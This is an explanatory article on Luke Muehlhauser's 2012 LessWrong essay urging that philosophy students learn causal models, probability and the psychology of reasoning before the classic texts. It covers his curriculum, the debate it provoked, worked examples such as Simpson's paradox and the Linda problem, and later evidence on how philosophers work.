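# Luke Muehlhauser's "Train Philosophers with Pearl and Kahneman, not Plato and Kant"

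## What did Muehlhauser propose?

Luke Muehlhauser published the short essay *Train Philosophers with Pearl and Kahneman, not Plato and Kant* on 6 December 2012 on LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality and artificial intelligence. University philosophy courses commonly begin with historical texts such as Plato's dialogues, Descartes' *Meditations* or Kant's ethics. Muehlhauser wanted students to begin with probability theory, logic, computer science and the psychology of reasoning, and to reach the traditional questions only later. The post drew 515 comments, and several commenters taught or had studied philosophy.

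Muehlhauser was then in his twenties and wrote a philosophy blog. He had been a fundamentalist Christian until he read contemporary atheist philosophers. He joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as an intern in April 2011 and became its executive director that November, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI, a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute until January 2013, was working towards what it called Friendly AI, advanced AI that reliably acts for human benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, had started LessWrong in 2009, and MIRI found many of its recruits there.

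Muehlhauser meant the post as a study guide for people outside philosophy departments, though it looks like a manifesto for the departments themselves. One commenter asked how he hoped to reform departments without starting a tribal fight, and suggested that he write for amateurs, the self-taught, and mathematics and computing students drawn to Friendly AI. Muehlhauser replied that he intended to do that. He did not expect to change universities quickly enough to make a difference, and he wanted to reach such people before a standard philosophical education had "mind-poisoned" them. Asked for his strategy beyond blogging, he named hundreds of hours of conversation with promising people and a list of worthwhile university classes that a colleague was compiling.

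### The curriculum

"Pearl" is Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose 1988 book made probabilistic graphical models famous. In these diagrams, each node is an uncertain quantity and the arrows show which quantities depend directly on which, with probabilities attached. If the arrows represent causes, the diagram is a causal model and can be used to calculate what would happen if somebody intervened. "Kahneman" is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* reviewed the research he and Amos Tversky had begun on heuristics (mental shortcuts) and biases (the systematic errors those shortcuts produce). Muehlhauser used the two names as shorthand for the best current formal methods and the best current science of human reasoning.

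Muehlhauser found two faults in beginning with Plato and Kant. First, he thought courses built on the old texts keep selecting for inexact thinkers. He opened with Bertrand Russell's remark that philosophy had mostly attracted people who loved big generalisations, which were all wrong, so few people with exact minds had taken it up. Second, he thought these courses teach students too much respect for methods that failed and that lost touch with twentieth-century mathematics and science. He pointed to the introductory syllabuses at New York University, Rutgers, Princeton, Michigan and Harvard. The two claims need different evidence, since a department could attract exact minds and still teach them badly.

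His remedy was a list of twelve exchanges, more of one thing and less of another. They fall into four groups:

| Subject | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and evidence | Bayesian rationality, heuristics and biases, debiasing | informal critical thinking |
| | mathematical logic, theory of computation | term logic |
| | probability theory, Bayesian scientific method | philosophy of science before 1980 |
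| | formal and computational epistemology | epistemology before 1980 |
| | causal models, psychology of causal perception | theories of causation before 1980 |
| Mind, language and art | psychology of concepts, machine learning | conceptual analysis |
| | cognitive psychology and neuroscience | philosophy of mind before 1980 |
| | linguistics, psycholinguistics | philosophy of language before 1980 |
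| | neuroaesthetics | aesthetics |
| Choice and morality | psychology of choice | philosophy of free will |
| | moral psychology, decision theory, game theory | intuitionist moral philosophy |
| The physical world | physics, cosmology | metaphysics before 1980 |

"Bayesian" refers to a rule for revising belief in a hypothesis H given evidence E, P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E). Confidence in H after seeing E depends on how probable H was beforehand and how probable E would be if H were true. Debiasing means training people to avoid the errors that psychologists have catalogued. Term logic is Aristotle's logic of syllogisms, which are built from statements such as "all men are mortal". Mathematical logic is its much stronger modern successor. The theory of computation studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve and how much time and memory it needs. Formal epistemology uses tools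 such as logic and probability theory to study knowledge and rational belief. Its computational branch treats the inquirer as an algorithm and studies whether that algorithm will arrive at the truth.

Conceptual analysis, in the second group, is the attempt to define a concept by testing definitions against intuitions, which are judgements about cases that seem right without conscious reasoning. In an earlier post, Muehlhauser had quoted an old example from the preface to *Rethinking Intuition*. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus defines justice in a way that requires people to return property and tell the whole truth. Socrates objects that it would be unjust to return weapons to an owner who has gone mad, so the definition fails. He doesn't argue for this judgement but relies on his listeners to share it. Muehlhauser proposed replacing conceptual analysis with the study of how minds and machines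 actually sort things into categories. Intuitionist moral philosophy, as he used the phrase, relies on similar intuitions about right and wrong. He proposed moral psychology (how people come to their moral judgements), decision theory (which choice is best under uncertainty) and game theory (which choice is best when the outcome depends on what others choose) instead. Neuroaesthetics is the neuroscience of how people respond to art and beauty.

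Muehlhauser named eight core readings for an introductory "mega-course". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, the standard textbook of the field, covers much of the material, with chapters on probability, graphical models, decision theory and machine learning. Peter Hinman's book covers mathematical logic, Michael Sipser's the theory of computation, and Kenneth Krane's modern physics with a little cosmology. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach explain the Bayesian view of scientific reasoning. The psychology readings are Keith Stanovich's *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, an Oxford handbook of thinking and reasoning, and a collection on the neuroscience of preference and choice. Neither Pearl's book nor Kahneman's is among the eight, so students would learn both men's subjects from textbooks and surveys. The list also has no linguistics text, although linguistics is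 one of the twelve recommendations.

Muehlhauser wrote that the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon University was the nearest existing model, and he wanted its approach taken further. Clark Glymour, whose work on causal models had spread into artificial intelligence, taught there. A reader who checked the department's spring 2013 catalogue found far more logic and computer science than most departments offer, but also political philosophy and Kant.

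Students would take up what Muehlhauser called the Big Questions only after this training. They might then also read twentieth-century analytic philosophy, the tradition of close argument that dominates English-speaking departments. He hoped the training would by then have "inoculated" them against that tradition's bad habits.

Muehlhauser used "not" in his title but "less" in his recommendations. When Jonathan Livengood, a philosopher who joined the discussion, questioned the post's picture of philosophy, Muehlhauser replied that he had written "more X, less Y" and never "X, not Y". Livengood suspected that most readers would take the harsher meaning anyway, and Muehlhauser hoped to do better next time. The post gives some grounds for the harsher reading, since it puts analytic philosophy at the end of the course and gives Plato and Kant no stated place.

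Six of the twelve exchanges are about the year 1980. Muehlhauser said that from about then, at least a few philosophers in these fields knew enough science, computing and mathematics to get things basically right. Some philosophers of mind, for instance, had simply decided to agree with what cognitive scientists were discovering. Commenters objected that Newton had deeply influenced Kant, and that Kant was an early proponent of the nebular hypothesis, which holds that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas. Another commenter thought that the philosophy of mind had been closer to LessWrong's own views before 1980 than after it. The date is a crude filter for a reading list because it sorts works by when they were written rather than by how much science their authors knew.

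### Quine, and the argument with Yudkowsky

The post was the last in a series that Muehlhauser began in March 2011. The series index, *Rationality and Philosophy*, by Muehlhauser (as lukeprog) and oooo, lists eleven posts. The first two are about the state of philosophy, the next several are about how the mind produces intuitions, and three more cover human concepts, metaphor and how intuitions differ between people. The tenth is about philosophers' own rationality. The eleventh is this post, in which Muehlhauser promised "the first of my recommendations" for better philosophical methods. The index, last updated in 2016, lists no twelfth post.

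The first post in the series, *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*, was much friendlier to the discipline. Muehlhauser told LessWrong's readers that academic philosophy already included their outlook, in the naturalism of the Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine (1908–2000). Naturalists treat philosophy as continuous with science, and the philosopher's own mind as one of the things science studies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine's view of the world "makes no sharp distinction between philosophy and empirical science". Verhaegh holds in *Setting Sail* that this kind of naturalism dominates contemporary analytic philosophy, largely because of Quine.

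Quine made his best-known argument for it in "Epistemology Naturalized" (1969), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology* explains. Descartes had wanted to put science on certain foundations. The logical empiricists of the early twentieth century had a related project, which was to translate statements about physical objects into statements about sensory experience. Quine thought both projects were hopeless, because no strict translation exists and no inference from sensory evidence to scientific theory can be certain. He concluded that the remaining task is to find out how human beings get from the stimulation of their senses to a theory of the world, which is a question for psychology.

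Critics replied that one cannot use science to show that science is trustworthy. Quine answered that this worry has little point once nobody hopes to deduce science from observation. Muehlhauser answered similarly, borrowing partly from Yudkowsky, that people have to use the minds they have to judge how far to trust them. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a harder objection. He argued that a description of how people form beliefs leaves out whether they ought to form them that way, and that without this question nothing deserving the name of epistemology is left. This objection applies less to Muehlhauser's curriculum than to Quine's essay, because the curriculum pairs psychology with probability and decision theory, which are theories of how one should reason and choose. It has more force against replacing, for example, the philosophy of free will with the psychology of choice, because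 a complete account of how people choose might still leave open when they deserve blame.

Yudkowsky rejected the comparison between LessWrong's philosophy and naturalism, and used free will as a test. He supposed that an ordinary naturalist would dismiss a will outside the chain of causes as nonsense and stop there. On LessWrong, the task was to identify the procedure in the brain that makes people feel they have such a will, and so explain why the debate arises at all. He compared agreement on the first step to grade-school arithmetic, which would not impress a mathematician. He added that he had invented his positions when Friendly AI required them and looked up the nearest philosophical equivalents afterwards. Muehlhauser answered that he had compared the two outlooks on about a dozen disputed matters, not only free will. In the comments, a professional philosopher suggested logical empiricism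 "with a computational twist" as a different ancestor for LessWrong.

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky ended the argument amicably, agreeing that philosophers can be useful and that it sometimes helps to speak their language. Muehlhauser accepted that Yudkowsky had reached his views independently, and lost interest in whether LessWrong counted as a branch of the mainstream.

Muehlhauser was always closer to Yudkowsky than the exchange suggested. Even the friendly post included a note advising most people not to spend their time on Quine or his followers, because statistics, AI and cognitive science would be far more useful to them. Eight days later, in *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline*, he complained that the naturalists, too, produced little of use for the amount they wrote. One of his explanations was that they had learned traditional philosophy first, so they adjusted its ideas piece by piece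 when they should have started afresh from science. The 2012 curriculum follows directly from that diagnosis by changing the order of training.

### A reading list with prerequisites

Several commenters thought nobody could teach the course. One pointed out that Hinman's logic book is a graduate text, and that a student would need roughly an undergraduate degree in pure mathematics, or some twenty other books, to benefit from it. They warned that a student who attempted it too early might gain only an illusion of understanding. Another estimated that machine learning alone would take most people three or four years, leaving no time for philosophy. A third, who liked the plan, expected it to take longer than a medical degree.

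Muehlhauser agreed that many of his choices presumed earlier training, because he thought philosophy should be a "Highly Advanced" subject that rests on mathematics and science, as string theory does. His reply is now part of the post, and Patheos' *Can you Cyrano de Bergerac your moral philosophy?* (2012), a blog notice published the same day as the post, quoted it.

The comparison with string theory understates the difficulty, because string theorists work through one long sequence of prerequisites, whereas Muehlhauser's students would work through several, from neuroscience to cosmology. A commenter suggested specialisation. Nearly all physicists learn calculus and linear algebra, but only some need group theory, and a moral philosopher might likewise skip subjects that a philosopher of physics needs. The curriculum would also be easier for the readers Muehlhauser had in mind. A computing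 student may cover the subjects of Sipser's and Russell and Norvig's textbooks as part of a degree, while a first-year philosophy student starts with no background in them.

Livengood, who could choose what he taught but could not redesign his department, said the mega-course looked more like a degree programme and asked for one or two courses that every department should offer. Muehlhauser's first choice was "The Science of Changing Your Mind", a class that did not yet exist. It would drill students in habits such as being specific and noticing when they reason towards a conclusion they want. It would draw on the work of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran training in thinking skills, once the Center's staff had learned which exercises worked.

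He considered courses that a teacher could run from existing books. He thought Scott Aaronson's class on philosophy and theoretical computer science demanded too much background. A course on probability and its consequences for the philosophy of science seemed more practical. Students would read the opening chapters of a textbook on graphical models, then Howson and Urbach. His other candidate was experimental philosophy, which uses surveys and experiments to find out what intuitions people have and what influences them. Livengood had just finished drafting a textbook on that subject with Justin Sytsma.

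## Why would causal models and psychology make better philosophers?

One LessWrong reader was due to teach undergraduates in about two years and planned to start them on Plato, Aristotle, Descartes and Kant. The reader was willing to be talked out of it, but could find no argument in the post and asked Muehlhauser for one. Another complained that he had simply asserted that students need more of whatever sounds scientific and less of whatever sounds prehistoric. Muehlhauser answered that the arguments were in his other posts, because he tried not to write twenty-page ones. Put together, they come to roughly this:

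1. Philosophers seldom have experiments or other outside checks that would settle a question, so they depend heavily on their own judgement.
2. Human judgement goes wrong in ways that psychologists have identified.
3. Some standard philosophical methods rest on false beliefs about how the mind works.
4. Logic, probability theory and causal models handle some philosophical questions better than unaided argument does.
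5. Students should therefore learn the psychology and the formal tools before they take up the questions.

Muehlhauser made the point about outside checks in the previous post of the series, a week earlier. He argued that scientists don't need to trust one another's reasoning because they can demand a decisive experiment. Philosophers usually can't demand one, and they remain divided. In the largest survey of philosophers at the time, 25% favoured deontology (an ethics of duties), 24% consequentialism (an ethics of outcomes) and 18% virtue ethics.

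Bayes' rule shows why weak evidence requires such careful reasoning. In its odds form, the rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose one person starts at 10 to 1 against a hypothesis and another at 10 to 1 in favour. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 moves them to 100 to 1 and 10,000 to 1 in favour, so both are convinced. Evidence with a ratio of 2 leaves them at 5 to 1 against and 20 to 1 in favour, so they still disagree, and whoever was wrong at the start is still wrong. Muehlhauser concluded that philosophers need training in reasoning even more than scientists do.

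Mathematicians agree with one another more than physicists do, even though they run no experiments. Muehlhauser's explanation was that mathematicians start from axioms and proven theorems, while philosophers start from substantive claims about the world, often supported by little more than intuition.

The conclusion also assumes that people who study these subjects reason better afterwards, which the list leaves out. Muehlhauser had doubts about this himself. He warned that knowing a lot about biases may just give someone more ways to dismiss views they dislike, so he wanted students to read about errors and also practise habits such as real curiosity.

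### Which treatment is better?

Causation is the philosophical subject on which Pearl's methods bear most directly, and a well-known set of medical data shows what they add. Doctors compared two treatments for kidney stones, with these cure rates:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
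| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than B on both small and large stones, yet B did better overall. This happened because doctors mostly gave A to patients with large stones, which are harder to cure. Stone size influenced both the choice of treatment and the result, so the overall figures mix the effect of the treatment with the effect of stone size.

Pearl's notation separates them. P(cure | A) is the proportion cured among patients who happened to get A. P(cure | do(A)) is the proportion who would be cured if somebody gave A to everyone. If stone size is the only thing that influenced both treatment and cure, the adjustment formula for a treatment T is

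P(cure | do(T)) = Σ P(cure | T, size) × P(size), summed over the two sizes.

Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. That gives 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.83 for A, and 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.78 for B. A is the better treatment by about five percentage points.

Now suppose that the rows of the same table recorded whether a patient's blood pressure was low or high *after* treatment. If the treatment works partly by changing blood pressure, comparing patients within each row would hide part of its effect. Provided nothing else influenced both treatment and cure, we should then trust the overall figures, which favor B. The numbers are the same in both cases, so we can't tell which treatment is better from the frequencies alone. We also need to know what causes what. This matters to philosophy because it counts against any theory on which a cause is whatever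 makes its effect more frequent.

The formula doesn't explain what causation is, though, because someone has to draw the diagram first, and its arrows already stand for causes. One commenter objected that causal diagrams "do not touch the why of causation". An exchange under the preceding post supports this objection, since Ilya Shpitser and Yudkowsky both knew the mathematics well but disagreed about what it describes. Shpitser, who worked on causal inference, held that causal claims are about what would change if someone intervened, and that a diagram of probabilities alone does not contain this information. Yudkowsky refused to treat interventions as fundamental, because physics has none, and looked for causality in the physical laws. Shpitser replied that at the level of the whole universe there are no agents to intervene and so no causality.

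### Linda the bank teller

The best-known example from heuristics and biases is a problem Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. They described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second.

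That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In symbols, P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist | teller), and multiplying P(teller) by a number no greater than 1 can't make it larger. If the chance that Linda is a bank teller is 5%, and 90% of bank tellers like her would be feminists, the chance of both is 4.5%. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people answer an easier question, how closely each option resembles the description. Adding "feminist" makes the option resemble Linda's description more closely, even though it lowers the probability.

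Critics suspected that people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman had tried adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" after "bank teller", and more than half still made the mistake. The mistake becomes much rarer when people have to say how many out of a hundred such women would fit each description, so the wording matters a good deal.

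A philosopher might easily make the same mistake. "Moral feelings evolved because they helped groups to cooperate" is a more satisfying explanation than "moral feelings evolved", but it is less likely to be true because it could be false in more ways.

One critic asked Muehlhauser to name a philosophical paper with a mistake that knowing Kahneman's work would have prevented, and a second paper with a mistake that knowing Pearl's work would have prevented. The request was fair because the Linda problem shows only that people in general make such errors. Muehlhauser's earlier posts contain two cases that come close, but both are about what philosophers assume when they consult their intuitions, not about causal models or the kind of error in the Linda problem.

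### The definition of knowledge

In *Concepts Don't Work That Way* (2011), Muehlhauser used the search for a definition of knowledge as an example of misdirected work. Philosophers wanted necessary and sufficient conditions, which every case of knowledge meets and nothing else does. They usually started from the idea that a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and she is justified in believing it.

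In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) reproduces one of them. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact Jones is driving a rented car, and by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but he doesn't seem to know it.

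One repair was to add that the belief must not rest on a false one. Philosophers responded with a counterexample in which James sees a robot that looks exactly like a dog in a field, while a real dog is hidden a few feet away. James is right that there is a dog in the field, and he arguably hasn't inferred it from anything false, but he still doesn't seem to know it. Decades of further repairs and counterexamples followed.

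Muehlhauser thought psychologists could explain why philosophers had failed to define concepts. McCloskey and Glucksberg asked people on two occasions whether, for example, an olive is a fruit. People changed their answers 22% of the time for borderline items, but less than 3% of the time for clear ones. Eleanor Rosch found that people agree closely about which members of a category are typical, and other psychologists found that people are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is. If the brain stored concepts as definitions, every member of a category should fit it equally well. Muehlhauser concluded that philosophers had been searching their intuitions for definitions that weren't there.

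A commenter answered that children recognise circles long before they learn that a circle is the set of points at the same distance from a centre, and that this doesn't make the definition any worse. Muehlhauser replied that many philosophers had meant to describe what is in people's heads, though he accepted that stipulated definitions can be useful. A more damaging result comes from psychology itself, where Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447. "Odd number" has an exact definition, which those people knew, so typicality ratings can't show that a concept lacks one.

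What the philosophers were looking for also matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some wanted the structure of the concept of knowledge, others wanted to know what knowledge itself consists of, and many left the question open. Pruss (2013), a philosopher who admits he looks down on more limited accounts, wants an account that works for all possible agents, and facts about how humans classify birds have little bearing on that.

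A philosopher, Linda Zagzebski, gave a better argument against the search in 1994, and it uses no psychology. For any condition added to justified true belief that doesn't guarantee truth, we can start with a justified belief that meets the condition but is false, then change the story so that the belief is true by luck. Suppose Mary, whose eyesight is good, sees a man in the living room and takes him for her husband, but he is her husband's brother. If her husband is also in the room, out of sight, then her belief that her husband is in the living room is true and justified, and her eyes are working properly, but she doesn't know that he is there.

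The encyclopedia entry, last revised in January 2026, reports that no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance. This supports Muehlhauser's low opinion of the search but not his explanation, and a student could have learned to abandon the search by reading Zagzebski. The entry also disputes his claim that most people had accepted the three-part definition for centuries. It calls that story "a bit of a convenient fiction" and traces the definition mainly to its twentieth-century critics.

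### Gödel and Schmidt

The other case is about whether philosophers may assume that readers share their intuitions. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined that an unknown man named Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, the theorem that made Kurt Gödel famous, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. John has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem. The question is whether John is talking about Gödel or Schmidt when he says "Gödel".

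On the descriptivist theory, a name refers to whoever best fits the description speakers associate with it, so John is talking about Schmidt. On the causal-historical theory, a name refers to the person who originally received it, and later speakers inherit that reference from earlier ones, so John is talking about Gödel. Kripke thought the second answer was obviously right, and many philosophers took this as strong evidence against descriptivism.

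In 2004 Edouard Machery and colleagues asked students in the United States and Hong Kong about the story. The American students gave Kripke's answer a little over half the time and the Hong Kong students about a third of the time. Muehlhauser reported the difference in *Intuitions Aren’t Shared That Way* (2012) and concluded that philosophers who understood the mind would never have assumed that everyone shares their intuitions. He could have made more of the American figure, since Kripke's "obvious" answer barely got a majority among students in his own country.

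Commenters objected that the students may have disagreed only about the words "refers to". Sytsma and Livengood had raised a related problem in 2011. The question doesn't make clear whether to answer from John's point of view or from that of the narrator, who knows about the theft, and clearer wording changed people's answers. In 2015 they and two colleagues reported that the ambiguity also affected Japanese participants, but that Japanese and American participants still differed even after the researchers accounted for it. The finding has therefore survived a serious challenge. In another of Muehlhauser's examples, a Gettier-style story about a friend's stolen Buick, 26% of Westerners and 56% of East Asians attributed knowledge, but later researchers mostly failed to find such a difference.

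The Harvard philosopher Richard Moran had a funnier objection to this kind of research. He said people can't understand a question about intuitions unless they have some philosophical background. Experimenters might therefore give their subjects what amounts to a philosophy class, with discussion of the question in small groups, assigned reading, a writing assignment with comments, and optional grading.

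A philosopher in the comments denied that intuitions are evidence. On this view, a thought experiment helps the reader notice a fact, such as that John is talking about Gödel, and the evidence is that fact, not anyone's feeling about it. Muehlhauser was unimpressed because he had seen philosophers similarly deny ever relying on definitions in the head. The reply also doesn't solve the practical problem. If half the readers notice one "fact" and half notice the opposite, each half still needs a reason to think the other is mistaken.

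### What the new subjects leave out

A newcomer to LessWrong objected to the curriculum's approach to ethics because moral psychology doesn't tell anyone which moral judgements are right. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought". Kim had raised much the same objection to Quine's epistemology. Another reader answered that moral psychology was included to explain where intuitions come from, and that Muehlhauser had added decision theory and game theory to cover what it doesn't.

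Under decision theory, a person should choose the action with the highest expected utility, the sum over possible outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome), where U measures how good each outcome is. The theory takes U as given, so it doesn't establish what people ought to value, and a sadist and a nurse can both follow it perfectly. Some commenters replied that "ought" only ever means what would serve a person's goals, perhaps the goals that person would have if fully informed. This is a respectable position in moral philosophy, but it needs an argument that neither psychology nor decision theory supplies.

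Psychology can still settle some questions that moral philosophers ask. Philosophers split about evenly on whether a person can sincerely judge something wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it. Muehlhauser pointed to patients with damage to the brain's reward system who seem to do this. He admitted in a note that weaker versions of the view that moral judgments always motivate might survive.

The same difficulty turns up elsewhere in the curriculum. One LessWrong commenter proposed to eliminate Gettier's problem, which Muehlhauser had called "a confused set of non-problems" in *Philosophy*, by defining knowledge as high probability assigned to something true. But in Gettier's example, Smith assigns high probability to something true, so by this definition he knows it. You might not care if you think probabilities are all anybody needs. The philosopher Edward Craig would disagree, since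 he thinks people use the concept of knowledge to pick out reliable informants, and Smith is a terrible informant about Brown. We can't use probability theory to decide between these views. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, sensibly defended formal training against a similar complaint about logic. He argued that learning formal logic may not tell you what logic is, but it gives you something to test your theories of logic against.

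One commenter, playing devil's advocate, defended old books by borrowing Yudkowsky's suggestion that science students would learn more if they had to make the discoveries themselves. The commenter argued that philosophy students already work this way, because their teachers hand them Plato or Descartes without saying who was right and expect them to find the mistakes. An undergraduate confirmed that their own course worked like this. A commenter countered that chemistry teachers spend a few days, not several semesters, on phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

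Phlogiston has an advantage as an exercise because the teacher knows the answer. A student who claims to have found the flaw in it can learn whether he has, whereas a bad objection to Plato's theory of forms may get a good mark. This suggests keeping some old texts whose errors later work has exposed. Another reader's reason for keeping old texts was that Hume reached correct conclusions from very little information, and one might learn from him how to do it. Somebody else suspected that Hume was lucky, since a few philosophers will be right if enough of them guess.

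### Linsenmayer's critique

Mark Linsenmayer, a host of the philosophy podcast *The Partially Examined Life*, thought that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky were mistakenly throwing out most of the philosophical tradition because its authors hadn't heard of cognitive biases. He said unscientific philosophy could at least be entertaining, and he held up David Chalmers as a model, a philosopher of mind who keeps up with the science and still takes metaphysics and the tradition seriously.

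Muehlhauser answered in January 2013 with *A reply to Mark Linsenmayer about philosophy*. He didn't object to people reading Heidegger as poetry (he watched *Game of Thrones* himself), but he thought anyone who wanted true beliefs had thousands of better things to read. That answers Linsenmayer on entertainment, but it is less of an answer to the commenters who valued philosophy for sharpening the mind or for asking questions that nobody else asks, because a person can want those things as well as the truth.

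He also denied having said that philosophy is useless without brain science. "Look at all the progress Hume and Frege made", he wrote, and neither knew any modern psychology. He claimed that scientific findings undermine many particular positions and methods. He gave two reasons for studying psychology early. A philosopher who knows how concepts work won't spend years looking for a definition of knowledge, and psychology is a large part of learning to reason well, which takes daily practice, like learning the piano. His main response about Chalmers was that Linsenmayer had offered no argument.

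If Hume and Frege could do so well without the training, it is at most helpful, not necessary. A commenter added that if Muehlhauser's remark that 90% of everything is "crap" holds for psychology too, philosophers who borrow from it might pick up fascinating nonsense and end up worse off.

However, Muehlhauser may have conceded more than he needed to. Frege and Hume had not read Pearl or Kahneman, but Frege largely invented the modern logic that the curriculum would teach, and Hume did his own psychology. He subtitled his *Treatise* an attempt to bring the experimental method into moral subjects, by which he meant the study of human nature.

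## Was he right about philosophy, and does such training work?

Muehlhauser's main evidence that philosophers neglect science and formal methods came from introductory syllabuses at five highly ranked US departments. He wrote that these courses spend a lot of time on "old dead guys" who knew no modern logic, probability theory or science, and on twentieth-century philosophers who reasoned from the armchair. He gave no counts, so "a lot" could mean a third of each course or nearly all of it.

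Commenters also questioned his choice of departments. The ranking he used put Oxford second in the English-speaking world, and Oxford offers joint degrees in philosophy with physics, mathematics and computer science. Pittsburgh, which is strong in the philosophy of science, had tied with Harvard for fifth place in the United States, but he apparently left it out because Harvard comes first alphabetically.

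He was probably right about the old texts, though. Open Syllabus, a database of millions of college syllabuses, ranks works by Plato, Aristotle, Descartes, Kant and Mill among the most frequently assigned in philosophy. The ranking covers courses at every level and doesn't show how much time classes spent on each work.

### Glymour's test and the four abstracts

Muehlhauser also drew on a suggestion by Clark Glymour of Carnegie Mellon that universities short of money could stop funding philosophy departments unless scientists and engineers found their work useful enough to cite. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood pointed out that if departments had to justify themselves by the outside money they brought in, research on free will, which Muehlhauser wanted less of, would do well. Livengood added that humanities departments get most of their funding for teaching anyway.

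Glymour continued to apply the standard in *Unpublished Reviews* (2018), where he assessed a journal issue on causality and the brain and found only one essay that a brain scientist could conceivably use. He thought the others mostly explained elementary science to philosophers who didn't know it. So philosophers can write about science constantly and still fail his test. The test is also a poor one for the discipline as a whole, because a brilliant argument about punishment may be of no use to an engineer. Even Frege would have struggled to pass it when he published his logic, because few people read it then.

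The original post had a third piece of evidence, which Muehlhauser later cut. He quoted the abstracts of four papers from leading journals, published between 2010 and 2012, and dismissed each with a one-line joke. According to a commenter, one paper reasoned about psychology, one drew on ancient philosophers, one argued about a definition, and one was about how believers experience great religious music.

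A reader who took no position on Muehlhauser's conclusion said that four hand-picked examples shouldn't persuade anyone who had absorbed LessWrong's lessons about evidence, and suggested choosing articles at random. Rob Bensinger did something close to that by listing the 2012 articles in *Noûs*, the second-highest-rated general philosophy journal, with their abstracts or introductions. The list included papers on how much morality can demand of people and on when an agent may choose freely between options.

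One reader went through the list and objected mainly to a paper on Kant's view of geometry. After Bensinger posted a longer extract from it, the reader withdrew most of the criticism and concluded that Muehlhauser's four abstracts were not at all representative. Another reader agreed that the selection had been misleading, but had glanced at recent issues of two other leading journals, *Mind* and *The Philosophical Review*, and found them more worrying. Nobody followed that up. The exercise was a good reason to cut the abstracts, but it is weak evidence of how much science philosophers use, because the readers were judging whether the papers seemed worthwhile.

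### Livengood's education

Livengood agreed that philosophers should spend more time on Pearl and Kahneman than on Plato and Kant. He said his own philosophy classes had already assigned more Kahneman and Tversky than Plato or Kant, and his teachers had told him that conceptual analysis doesn't work. In the first-year logic course he now taught, he spent less than one lecture on Aristotle and covered modern logic, some set theory and some probability. He was also finishing a graduate seminar on causation in which two students were writing about decision theory, two about using causal models to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and only one about a historical topic.

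Muehlhauser replied, with good reason, that Livengood's education was unusual. The head of Livengood's dissertation committee had co-written with Glymour the work on causation that Pearl built on. Another member was Edouard Machery, who ran the Gödel and Schmidt study.

Livengood accepted that his training might be odd but doubted that it was rare. He listed other departments with many people working on decision theory, the philosophy of physics or experimental philosophy. Two of them, Michigan and Rutgers, were among Muehlhauser's five. He estimated that 20–25% of philosophical education in the top 25 departments resembled his own, but called this an educated guess and said that Muehlhauser had no data either.

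Muehlhauser's syllabuses were for introductory undergraduate classes, while Livengood was mostly describing graduate school. Livengood conceded that Muehlhauser might be right about undergraduates, but added that undergraduate physics was hardly more up to date. Another commenter made the same point about the hard sciences in general, saying that students need years to reach the research of 1980. The reply was that Newton's mechanics still works for ordinary objects at ordinary speeds, so a physics student who learns it first has learned something true.

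### What philosophers publish

Better data on philosophical research appeared after the debate had ended. Joshua Knobe (2015) compared highly cited papers in the philosophy of mind from the late twentieth century with highly cited papers from 2009 to 2013. Most of the older papers used no empirical evidence, while only a small minority of the newer ones did without it. Most of the newer papers cited the results of empirical studies, and a sizeable share reported original experiments. This is a large change, and it happened mostly before Muehlhauser wrote. It may be smaller across the field as a whole, because psychologists also cite experimental papers, which makes those papers more likely to appear in a highly cited sample.

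Samuel Fletcher and colleagues (2021) classified samples of philosophy papers from the late 2000s and the late 2010s by the formal methods they used. The proportion using logic stayed about the same, while the proportion using probability roughly tripled. The increase extended beyond any one branch of philosophy and beyond the simplest uses of probability. Muehlhauser's complaint about probability was therefore much fairer in 2012 than it would have been by the end of the decade. His complaint about science was already out of date for the philosophy of mind, at least for the most cited papers.

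Bensinger, who had defended the journals in 2012, still thought years later that philosophers lacked technical skill. In *Deflationism isn’t the solution to philosophy’s woes* he argued that LessWrong outperforms analytic philosophy, even though most of its users do philosophy in their spare time. One of his examples was a paper by Marcus Hutter introducing philosophers to Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of learning from evidence that starts by giving more weight to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can express. It had 96 citations, while a 2010 paper on whether wholes are more fundamental than their parts had 808.

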